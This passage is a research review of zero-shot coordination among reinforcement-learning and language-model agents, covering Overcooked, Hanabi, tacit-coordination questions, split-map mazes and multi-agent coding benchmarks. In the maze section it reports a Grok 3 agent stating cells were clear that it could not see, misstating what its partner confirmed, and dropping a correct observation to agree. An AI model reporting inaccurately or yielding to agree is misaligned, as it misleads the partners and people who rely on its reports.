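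Jha and colleagues kept the five standard kitchens out of their cross-environment agents' training and gave every method 3 billion training steps. The cross-environment agents still had better cross-play scores in those kitchens than agents trained there, including fictitious co-play agents. In 100 other new kitchens, the fictitious co-play agents earned nothing, and neither did agents trained with E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict its actions. Extra training in one standard kitchen improved the cross-environment agents' cross-play there but made it worse in new kitchens.

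Training in varied kitchens can't remove every convention, though. Practising on more roads in their own country wouldn't prepare drivers who keep left to meet drivers who keep right. Jha and colleagues recognise a related problem: agents from separate training runs might score well together only because they all happened to learn the same habit. They therefore also paired agents trained by different methods, and their own agents did well in that test too.

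In May 2026 a third proposal appeared, along with a comparison that included fictitious co-play, E3T and cross-environment training. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create new partners by making certain states costly. They pick a state $\tilde{s}$ from earlier play and penalise a partner for getting close to it:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde{s}\rVert + \epsilon}$$

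where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the state lies on the usual route from the onions to the pot, for example, the partner learns a detour. The main agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half the time with such partners, without being told which state they are avoiding.

Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a dish, would produce a useless partner. The program therefore estimates how much blocking each state reduces the reward, $\Delta V$, and by the end of training it chooses states to block with probability proportional to $e^{-\Delta V}$. A state whose $\Delta V$ is 3 higher than another's is then blocked about a twentieth as often.

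Kang and colleagues compared training methods in a game where four agents have to reach four different goals, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Self-play agents averaged 990.0 with their own copies but 77.4 with agents from other training runs. When paired with agents from other runs, agents trained with fictitious co-play scored 236.3 and those trained with state blocking scored 957.2.

The next table shows average cross-play scores from their Overcooked experiments. The last row gives the average number of soups delivered per one-minute game in a study with 40 people.

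| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | E3T | Cross-environment | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 38 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 98 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 165 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 105 | 81 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 226 | 251 | 493 |
| Soups with people | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | – | 2.9 |

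State blocking came first in four of the five kitchens and close to first in the fifth. It isn't clear how much of its lead would remain in a stricter test, since Kang and colleagues chose its settings separately for each kitchen, using experiments that measured the same cross-play scores. But the blocked partners do seem to matter, because the score in Counter Circuit dropped from 168 to 38 without them.

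Cross-environment training did worse here than in Jha and colleagues' own experiments, and fell behind fictitious co-play in four of the five kitchens. Even ordinary self-play, the simplest method, averaged 138 in cross-play in Gessler and colleagues' version of Forced Coordination and 10 in Kang and colleagues' version. Because results vary this much between laboratories, scores from different papers are a poor guide to which method is better.

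Cross-environment training has the advantage of producing one agent for all kitchens. It took 44 hours, while state blocking took about two and a half hours per kitchen and has to start again for each new one. For a robot that will work in thousands of homes, the ability to handle a new kitchen may matter more than a higher score in a familiar one.

The last row of the table is the most surprising. Fictitious co-play had higher cross-play scores than E3T in every kitchen, but people delivered nearly twice as many soups with E3T. Jha and colleagues also found that E3T did better than fictitious co-play when the partners were people. Cross-play between runs of the same method is easy to measure, but it can rank methods wrongly for human partners. The choice of test partners can therefore decide which method looks best.

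The dispute is partly about words, because a new partner also brings new states, and state blocking uses states to create new partners. In practice, the remedy depends on why an agent fails. If it could see what its partner was doing but had never been in that situation, training in more varied states or kitchens should help. If its partner's signal could mean two different things, practicing in more states won't show which one is meant. The agent then needs some partners that use one meaning and some that use the other, with enough time to find out which meaning each partner uses.

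### People as partners

People are the hardest partners to prepare for, and they care about more than the score. Jha and colleagues had 80 people play in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Pairs with the E3T agent, which had trained in those kitchens, scored higher than pairs with the cross-environment agent, which had not. Yet people rated the cross-environment agent more favorably on all seven questions about working with it, including how well it adapted and how frustrating it was. It also collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that gives way to its partner may lose points when the partner's plan is poor. In a milder case from Strouse and colleagues, two comparison agents delivered about the same number of soups with people, but participants clearly preferred the one trained with an imitator of human play.

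The same split appeared in Hanabi. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play with an other-play agent and with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules, without telling them which was which. Scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but people clearly preferred SmartBot and generally had a negative view of the learned agent. Other-play had beaten self-play by a wide margin with Hu and colleagues' board game players, but it still didn't produce a partner that people liked or trusted. A designer who looked only at scores would have missed this, and people may stop using a partner they dislike.

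Studies with people are slow and hard to repeat, so most researchers first test with agents trained to imitate people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared such imitators with the people they had learned from, using how the two players divided the cooking and deliveries in three Overcooked kitchens. The imitators didn't cover the full range of human play, so tests with them can't give a complete comparison of methods, according to the paper.

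In the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević and colleagues (2025) tried to provide better stand-ins for human Hanabi players. They trained artificial players on a large collection of human games and host them on a server, where other researchers can test agents with them but can't download them for training. They also released only 3,079 human games, to encourage methods that need little human data. Keeping the artificial players private means they stay held out from training and lets laboratories compare results on equal terms.

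Even a good stand-in may miss how people change their play during a game. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their participants learned to work around the self-play agents, for example by keeping out of the way once they knew which route an agent would take. They think this is why those agents did less badly with people than with the imitator, which couldn't adapt. A fixed stand-in can therefore make an inflexible but predictable agent look worse than it would be with a person who adapts to it.

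## Whether language-model agents coordinate without talking

The agents in these experiments learned each game from scratch, so their habits came from their training partners. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may not need special training to work with strangers. Models from different companies learned from much of the same text, so they should have learned the same conventions, and the same options should stand out to them. Each can also predict that this is true of its partner. These shared expectations would give them focal points, which would let them coordinate without a plan in almost any task that words can describe.

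For this to work, even models trained on similar text must choose the same option often enough to justify the risk, and they must detect when no option stands out.

### What stands out to a language model

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models 28 questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question lists Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Depending on the instructions, the player picks an option, guesses what a partner picked, or tries to match a partner who is also trying to match. The main results cover Qwen2-72B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B and three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, all open models from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

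The score is a normalised coordination index. If $n_j$ of $n$ answers name option $j$, and there are $m$ options, it is

$$\text{NCI} = m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The sum is the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same. Random choice gives an index of about 1, and complete agreement gives $m$. With five options, an index of 2.5 means that two players match half the time.

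When told to match a partner, people scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. The Llama models scored 2.24 and 2.50, and the Qwen models 1.92 and 2.14. These models have focal points and match each other about as often as people do. But these scores are for models matched within one family. Aharon and colleagues found that models coordinated worse across families, and that people clearly outperformed the seven models taken together on the Nottingham questions.

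The models' focal points also differ from people's. When trying to match a partner, most people chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the options were four US states and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. That works only if both agents see the list in the same order, and agents from two companies may not. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

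One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People scored 4.33 when they tried to match, mostly by choosing money. Trying to match didn't help the models, which scored 2.71 when they tried and 2.8 when they simply picked. More reasoning didn't help GPT-oss either, and its longer explanations often ended with the first option listed. Adding GPT-oss-120B's answers to people's lowered the index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham, compared with people alone.

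Telling the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham raised their scores to the human level or above. They then chose Saturday night almost every time on the question about days. The prompt gave them a shared background that two strangers might not have, and that background sometimes misled them. GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

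GPT-oss did better with people in a bargaining game where the board suggests an answer. Two players each have a square on a 9-by-9 board and decide separately who should get each disc. If they agree, the player they chose earns the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. GPT-oss-120B, paired with a person's recorded choices, earned a combined total of about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people and 47 for a person with GPT-oss-20B. A simple program that gave each disc to the player whose square was nearer earned more, scoring 66 or 76 with a person, depending on which of the two positions it played.

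### Success with unfamiliar partners

An earlier study, *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023), reached an encouraging conclusion about unfamiliar partners. GPT-4-turbo played Overcooked with an agent trained to imitate people. In the Counter Circuit layout, it scored 140 from one starting position and 100 from the other, while an agent trained with a human imitator scored 69.5 and 57.6. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, GPT-4-turbo scored 180 and 200, below the 300.3 and 217.1 of a method designed for human partners. GPT-4-turbo played only one game from each position, and it chose actions such as "pick up an onion" while an ordinary program carried out the individual steps.

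In Hanabi, GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.66 points with a copy of itself, 15.00 with a first-level off-belief agent and 12.00 with a fourth-level one. An agent trained by self-play averaged 23.66 with its own copy, but only 11.33 and 8.00 with the same two off-belief agents. Agashe and colleagues concluded that language-model agents are robust to new partners. But GPT-4-turbo's score with its own copy was 10 points lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall, and a first-level off-belief agent is an easy partner because it takes hints literally. Each average comes from three games. None of the unfamiliar partners was a language model, so the study doesn't directly test whether shared training text helps language models coordinate.

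The same study suggests why GPT-4-turbo did better in Overcooked than in Hanabi. On multiple-choice questions about game situations, the model was right more than 80% of the time about the surroundings or the rules, but less than 40% of the time about the best action for the team. That weakness matters less in Overcooked, where a cook can usually find something useful to do, than in Hanabi, where a player has to work out what its partner meant.

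Hayler and colleagues provide better evidence for the shared-text argument using a game called Hint-Guess. Each card has a number and a letter. One player, the hinter, knows which card in the partner's hand is the target and shows a card from their own hand as a hint. Suppose the partner holds 1A and 2B, the target is 2B, and the hinter has only 1A and 3C. Showing 1A would suggest the wrong card, so the hinter shows 3C. The partner can reason that a hinter who meant 1A would have shown 1A.

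Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast played this game with one another. They won every game that needed an exact match, a similar card or this kind of elimination, and 92% of those that combined similarity with elimination. Models from four companies made the same human-like inferences without agreeing on anything beforehand. They occasionally failed in other games. Grok 4.1 Fast once received a hint identical to the target, but sorted both hands, matched the cards by position and guessed the wrong card.

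### Nine small games

Hint-Guess was an addition to the main experiment, in which Hayler and colleagues used nine small games to isolate different coordination problems. They tested two kinds of agent. A text agent receives a description of the game, its role and what has happened so far, and chooses one action at a time. A code agent receives the description and writes a program with instructions for both players. The researchers tested code agents with strangers by pairing one program's instructions for the first player with another program's instructions for the second. The prompts told the models to expect independently built partners and to aim for high cross-play scores.

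The table shows how often each kind of agent failed, meaning the team's reward was at or below a low threshold, such as 0 in Cat and Dog. The text agents played with copies of themselves. Five models wrote the programs for the code agents: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The last two columns average over all five.

| Game | Task | Grok 4.1 Fast, text | GPT-5.2, text | Code, same program | Code, different models |
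|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal an animal or show it | 53% | 9% | 0% | 51% |
| Ad Hoc Conventions | Play a similar game for ten rounds | 4% | 16% | 0% | 39% |
| Permuted signals | The same, but buttons trigger unknown signals | 8% | 14% | 9% | 28% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card; one code is best | 23% | 10% | 1% | 31% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card; two codes are equally good | 21% | 20% | 0% | 3% |
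| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that can't hold both for long | 14% | 10% | 24% | 18% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other at a narrow point | 0% | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a matching row and column | 34% | 22% | 0% | 7% |
| Permuted Levers | Match levers that have no shared numbers | 2% | 2% | 38% | 12% |

Hayler and colleagues consider these two text agents' failure rates high in seven of the nine games, but their standard is strict, since they want rates near zero. In Ad Hoc Conventions, Grok 4.1 Fast failed 4% of the time but averaged 95.8 out of 100, while a pair that always shows the answer earns only 50. Code agents did much worse with strangers in that game, averaging 25.5 when the two players' programs came from different models, compared with 96.3 when both followed the same program.

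Tiny Hanabi Fixed is the main exception. Each player has a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this before choosing. They score 8 if both choose B, regardless of their cards. They can score 10 if the first player uses A and C to signal which card they hold, and either matching of letters to cards works if both players use it. This is much like Cat and Dog, yet programs from different models averaged 9.53. They independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. Other-play and off-belief learning can't use such a cue, so they score 8.

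The same habit does harm in the original Tiny Hanabi, where the only code that can always earn 10 uses A for card 2 and C for card 1. There is no tie to break, but programs from different models averaged 6.48, less than the safe 8. Some used the best code, while others followed the alphabet. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote a program in which A meant card 1 and B meant card 2, and described this as natural.

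In another game, one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different lever is labeled "big red arrow". Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Either choice would work if both agents made it. Labels give language models an extra way to coordinate, but the models also have to agree on when to use them.

### Opposite signals that both seem natural

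In Cat and Dog, an agent can guarantee 5 by removing the barrier, or use the light and earn either 10 or -10. In one game between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer one code, then reasoned that switching the light on usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, as the second player, took the light as an active warning, called "light on = dog" the natural convention, and didn't consider bailing out.

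The programs had similar trouble. Many matched the cat with "on" because they put cat before dog and on before off. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which matches the cat with "off". Separate programs by Gemini 3 Pro averaged 10 with each other, and those by GPT-5.2 averaged 9.54. With programs by other models, they averaged -1.63 and -3.03. Each model's programs followed a consistent convention that other models' programs didn't reliably share. Claude Opus 4.5's programs weren't consistent even with each other, averaging -7.50, although that figure comes from only three pairs.

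Hayler and colleagues asked each text agent for its move 100 times in the same situation. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched the light on whether they saw a cat or a dog, so their partner couldn't tell from the light which animal it was. One possible reason is that a text agent only has to decide about the animal in front of it, and "on" may seem a sensible signal for either one. A code agent has to write down what to do for both animals together. This may be why Grok 4.1 Fast's programs averaged 10 when they played both roles, while its text agent averaged -0.75 with a copy of itself.

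Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made things worse, though it should have helped if they had a consistent sense of what is natural. GPT-5.2 had removed the barrier about 75% of the time, but after this message it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched the light on, whichever animal it saw. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had almost always chosen the safe plan of removing the barrier, but their rate of doing so when they saw a dog fell from over 95% to around 50%.

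Rewording the description without changing the rewards also changed what the models did. With a red and a blue light in place of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the barrier more often, but Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also bailed out more often, and more often still when the description was in German. Translation could also reverse a code based on alphabetical order, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Two agents might therefore disagree just because they read the same website in different languages.

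### Newer models and more reasoning

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is far larger than Qwen3-14B but did worse in Cat and Dog, so general capability is a poor guide to coordination here. More reasoning gave mixed results. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often relied on a convention that its partner didn't share. For three newer models, Hayler and colleagues measured only the first player's choices. The table shows how often each model removed the barrier. Each used the light the rest of the time, so none bailed out.

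| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Claude Opus 5 became much more careful when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol took the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2. These figures don't show how often the signals would have worked, since nobody was there to read them.

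A small cross-play test included some newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the barrier in all 20 of its games as first player, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had consistently used the light. Pairings of different models among Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 averaged 2.9, still below the guaranteed 5. Each pairing played only five games, so this average is rough.

Capability seems to help more in full-size Hanabi, which also demands planning and memory. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ramesh and colleagues in which teams of different models scored higher when the models were stronger. The strongest agents, helped by a program that worked out what the hints implied, averaged about 15 points, compared with over 20 for experienced human players.

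### When partners have to act differently

Shared habits help when both agents should do the same thing, but in many tasks they should do different things. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, a classic computer science problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, every fork is taken and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

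Hasan and BusiReddyGari reported results for one model at a time, so all five philosophers seem to have been copies of the same model. At each step, a philosopher could take the left or right fork, put its forks down, or wait. The philosophers exchanged no messages and played 20 or 30 games in each setting. The table shows how many games ended in deadlock or ran out of time.

| Model | All act at once | Philosophers take turns |
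|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random actions | 13% | 0% |

When the models acted simultaneously, all of them deadlocked more often than random players, although GPT-5.2's difference could be due to chance. Random players avoid some deadlocks because they don't all make the same choice. However, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 served about 50% more meals than random players. Taking turns solved the problem for three of the five models because each philosopher could see what the previous one had done. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed, mostly because it waited too much and ran out of time.

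Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Advice to consider what the others would do reduced deadlocks from 90% of games to 5%. Deadlocks disappeared when even-numbered philosophers had to reach right first and odd-numbered ones left first. One round of messages before each move lowered the rate only to 87%, but three rounds lowered it to zero. The model matters too, because under the same protocol GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari therefore go too far when they conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines the outcome. The even-and-odd rule also requires prior agreement, which strangers wouldn't have.

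The same difficulty arises with two agents in Hayler and colleagues' Narrow Tunnel game. They based it on a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that each kept trying to let the other through. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent travelling right gives way, and GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that agent goes first. When these programs are paired, both agents wait if Claude's program controls the agent travelling right, and both try to enter if GPT-5.2's does. The text agents almost never failed in this game, perhaps because they could reconsider after every move.

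In Permuted Levers, a stranger can be a better partner than a copy. Two players, each with its own numbering of the same five levers, choose a lever in each of ten rounds and earn 1 point whenever they choose the same one. A program written by Claude Opus 4.5 starts with its own lever 1, then switches to its partner's lever if that lever has a higher number in its own numbering, and otherwise stays. If two copies of this program fail to match in the first round, both see a higher number and swap levers. Both then see a lower number and stay, so they never match. They match in the first round one time in five, so they average 2 points.

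DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a program that also starts with its own lever 1 but then copies its partner's last lever until they match. When it plays with Claude's program, the two swap levers in the second round. In the third, Claude's program stays with its lever and DeepSeek's program chooses the same one. They earn at least 8 points because their rules are different.

### How reliable a shared habit has to be

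The encouraging and discouraging results are judged by different standards of success. Aharon and colleagues compare models with people and with random choice. In their matching questions, a failed attempt earns nothing and there is no safe alternative, so any habit that beats chance is worth using. By that standard, matching half the time on a question with five options is a good result.

In Cat and Dog, the same reliability would be too low, because a signal has to work more than 75% of the time to beat removing the barrier. Programs from different models failed in 51% of games. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, if a failed signal earns nothing, signalling beats the safe payoff of 8 only when it works more than 80% of the time. Programs from different models failed 3% of the time, so relying on the alphabet was the better choice. The models share some habits that are reliable enough to use with unfamiliar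 partners, but they are poor at identifying them.

How much a misunderstanding matters also depends on whether the agents can correct it. In Overcooked, a cook who expected its partner to fetch a dish can see that this hasn't happened and fetch one itself. A wrong guess in Cat and Dog ends the game. This may partly explain why GPT-4-turbo did well with an unfamiliar cook, while much newer models fail in a far simpler game.

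Two models may not both follow a convention, even if both could have learned it from people. Hayler and colleagues describe a game in which Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 played a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. GPT-5.2 held a useless yellow 1, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1, and had just drawn a playable red 1. Gemini 3 Pro hinted at both 1s to point out the new one. Experienced human players usually avoid hinting at cards that can't be played. GPT-5.2 interpreted the hint according to this convention, inferred that both cards were playable, and played the older one. The team lost its only life and scored zero.

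## Whether conversation lets language-model agents coordinate

Most of the failures in these games would disappear if the agents could talk. In Cat and Dog, Alice could tell Bob which animal she saw. In Narrow Tunnel, one agent could offer to wait. Language models can put almost any plan into words, so it seems that two unfamiliar agents could agree on what to do without relying on conventions or focal points.

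But this works only if both agents mean the same thing by the same words. If two drivers meet head-on and one says "I'll take the left side", the other needs to know whose left. The agents also have to report honestly and accurately, and do what they promised. They also need a way to settle whose plan to follow, because two drivers who say "you go first" at the same moment are still stuck. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's dining philosophers had a similar problem, since one round of messages barely reduced their deadlocks.

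### Mazes that neither agent can see in full

In *The Collaboration Gap* (COLM 2026), Davidson and colleagues tested whether models that can solve a maze alone can also solve it with a partner through conversation. They chose mazes because psychologists had used them to study how people develop shared descriptions. The same maze can be described by its rows and columns or by its shapes, and neither is more correct.

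Each maze was a 6-by-6 grid in which 30% of the cells were walls and the shortest route took seven to nine steps on average. Each agent received a copy of the map with a random half of the cells replaced by question marks, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents could move one cell at a time, and only after both had agreed. Hitting a wall ended the game. They had up to 50 turns to talk. Apart from a phrase to say on reaching the goal, they received no instructions on how to describe the maze or lay out their messages.

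Since the agents could use any notation, GPT-4.1 read each transcript and extracted the moves. A program then checked the route under many possible coordinate systems and kept the most favourable reading. If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the agents' last valid position is $b$ steps from the goal, they score

$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. The score is negative if the agents end up farther away than they started.

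The researchers tested 32 models, from small open ones to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model first attempted mazes alone, once with the full map and once with the two half-maps side by side, to test whether it could combine them. Each model then played 100 games with a copy of itself, and selected pairs of different models played at least 50.

With the full map, about half the models were nearly perfect. About a third did significantly worse with the split map, and almost all did significantly worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves. Distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, declined the most. GPT-5 nano reached the goal in only 5% of games with its copy. Neither dialogue length nor the turn limit explains the drop, because the dialogues were short and few failed pairs ran out of turns.

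A pair faces a harder task than a single agent, which writes out its whole route and can review it once. If two agents misunderstand each other on 5% of moves and never notice, they will complete an eight-step route $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ of the time. A fairly small rate of misunderstanding can therefore cause a large drop in the score.

The best model, GPT-5, had hardly any gap. It succeeded in 97% of games with a copy of itself, and Davidson and colleagues traced the few failures to their grading program. Its performance also dropped little on 8-by-8 and 10-by-10 mazes. All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study is better evidence about how conversations go wrong than about how often they do in current models.

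### How two copies of Grok 3 walked into a wall

One of the published dialogues shows how easily shared reference can fail. Two copies of Grok 3 started in the top-left corner and first had to decide whether to move right or down. Only the first agent could see that the cell to the right was clear, and only the second could see that the cell below was a wall.

| Cell | Contents | First agent | Second agent |
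|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 | Clear | Sees it and calls it (1,2) | Can't see it |
| Row 2, column 1 | Wall | Can't see it, but reports (2,1) as clear | Sees it and calls it (1,2) |

The first agent wrote coordinates as row, then column, without saying so, and suggested moving right to (1,2). The second agent wrote the column first, so it used (1,2) for the wall below. It replied that (1,2) was a wall and proposed moving down to (2,1), which the first agent had wrongly reported as clear. The first agent then agreed that (1,2) was a wall, "even though it appears as a path on mine". It also claimed that the second agent had confirmed (2,1) as clear, although the second agent had said it couldn't see that cell, and the two agreed to move down into the wall.

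The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same in either order, so agreeing on them didn't expose the mix-up. But the second agent listed four walls, and the first had reported three of those coordinates as clear, so either at least one report was wrong or the agents meant different things by the same coordinates. Neither agent looked for the cause, and the first gave up a correct observation to agree with its partner.

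These agents were copies of one model and still used different notation, so having the same training doesn't guarantee the same notation. The false report about (2,1) did as much damage as the mixed-up coordinates, because the second agent relied on it when it proposed the fatal move.

### Opening messages and who speaks first

Stronger models often prevented this kind of mistake in their first message. When o3 opened a game, it stated that row 0, column 0 was the top-left corner, listed every cell on its map, asked about particular hidden cells and checked where its partner was. GPT-4.1 mini only described the cells next to the start and asked what its partner could see nearby. Both models could solve the mazes alone.

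Psychologists use the term *grounding* for establishing a shared understanding. Davidson and colleagues had language models annotate about 2,600 dialogues from 53 pairs for signs of it, such as agreeing on the start and goal, sharing maps and combining them early. Pairs with higher grounding scores got farther through the maze, with a correlation of 0.69. Agents that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, while those that worked out their route as they went averaged 0.47. After adjusting for factors such as model strength, planning ahead had no measurable benefit without grounding, but added about 0.24 to the maze score when grounding was complete. This makes sense, because an agent can't plan a route through cells it has no information about from either map. The analysis is observational, though, so some other habit of good pairs could account for part of the link.

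The opening also influenced what the partner did. Games between o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. Most other pairings also did better when the stronger model began. In one game, GPT-4.1 mini began by suggesting a move to the right "to reveal more of the maze", although moving reveals nothing. o3 replied with row and column numbers, but it described only a few nearby cells and proposed the next step, much as its partner had. Weaker models also copied strong openings.

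This suggests a simple remedy that Davidson and colleagues call *relay inference*. They had o3 write the opening message to a weaker model, then replaced o3 with another copy of that weaker model. That one message substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the map, so it couldn't have given away the whole route. It mainly supplied a notation that the weaker agents could follow. Bringing in o3 after two weak agents had started talking was less effective, especially if they had talked for longer.

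A company that doesn't know which model its partner will run could use this method and pay for a strong model only at the start. However, the two agents left to finish the maze were always copies of one model. The experiment also fixed which agent spoke first. If two companies both start with a strong model, their agents could still send different notations at the same time.

### When disagreement helps

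Copies of the same model disagreed less often than different models did, with odds of disagreement 0.60 times as high. If different models disagreed in half their games, copies would disagree in about 38%. When copies did disagree, they were just as likely as other pairs to argue about strategy or notation rather than facts.

Fewer disagreements don't necessarily mean better cooperation. The Grok 3 pair would have done better if the first agent had insisted on what it saw. In another game, Grok 3 mini proposed a move to (2,2), and Gemini 2.5 Flash objected that its map showed a wall there. Grok 3 mini pointed out that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed a clear path. Gemini checked and admitted that it had misread its own map, and the two continued. They could settle the dispute because Gemini had written down its whole map before they began to argue, so Grok 3 mini could check the objection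 against it.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher with some other models than with a copy of itself, averaging 0.48 with the copy and 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini spoke first. The two copies sometimes kept sending each other requests to confirm a move they had already agreed on. In other games they split up and explored separately. The instructions didn't clearly forbid this, but the grading program couldn't handle it, so the 0.48 average probably understates how well they cooperated.

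### Talking during a longer task

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation in a survival world called Alem, where games are much longer than a maze, which takes only a few dozen messages. Teams of three explore, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some tasks require two or all three agents to act on the same target in the same time step. In others, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short window. Agents can message the whole team at every step and keep private notes.

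The main experiment tested 13 models, each in a team with two copies of itself. Tessera and colleagues scored coordination tasks separately from ordinary ones, as a percentage of the highest possible reward. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 13.8% and 11.8% on ordinary tasks, but 17.5% and 4.2% on coordination tasks. GPT-5.4's agents did poorly on tasks that needed a joint plan even though they interacted with their teammates, trading with each other more than any other model's agents did.

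When the researchers switched off messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and the score of Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. Their scores on ordinary tasks changed much less. This is good evidence that conversation can help language models coordinate. The content of the messages may matter too. Gemini agreed on timing in 36% of its messages and Gemma in 22%, and tasks with a shared moment or a short window depend on timing. Reducing Gemini's reasoning to the lowest setting lowered its coordination score to 9.7%, and its messages became much shorter.

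Tessera and colleagues also tried six teams that mixed different models. All six scored lower on coordination than the average of the same models in teams of copies, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Five of the six did better on ordinary tasks. The researchers suggest that different models may have trouble aligning their conventions or plans. But teams would show such a drop even if all the agents understood each other perfectly. Suppose a joint task succeeds only if all three agents do their part, which they do with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Then

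$$p_1p_2p_3 \le \frac{p_1^3+p_2^3+p_3^3}{3}$$

The left side is the mixed team's chance of success, and the right side is the average for the three teams of copies. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the mixed team succeeds 32% of the time and the teams of copies average 39%. One unreliable member can make a joint task fail even when the other two are reliable, so the result doesn't show that members of the mixed teams misunderstood each other.

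### Promises that a partner can't check

Conversation helped much less in *CooperBench*, a test with pairs of coding agents. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same codebase. The features are compatible, but they usually involve overlapping code. Each agent works on its own machine and can't see its partner's files, though either can send a message at any time. At the end, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

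Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. The gap was similar for MiniMax-M2. Two smaller Qwen models did poorly even alone, so their success rates had less room to fall. In a small follow-up with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

The comparison favours the single agent because it can read both descriptions and run the combined program before it finishes. The pair can't test or repair the merged code. Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams but didn't have people do these tasks. Human programmers would also struggle if they couldn't fix a bad merge.

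The researchers ran the same pairs of agents with and without messages, which makes the effect of messages easier to interpret. Agents used up to 20% of their steps to communicate. With messages, most models' changes conflicted less often, but none of the five models succeeded significantly more often. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't work together. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code would use.

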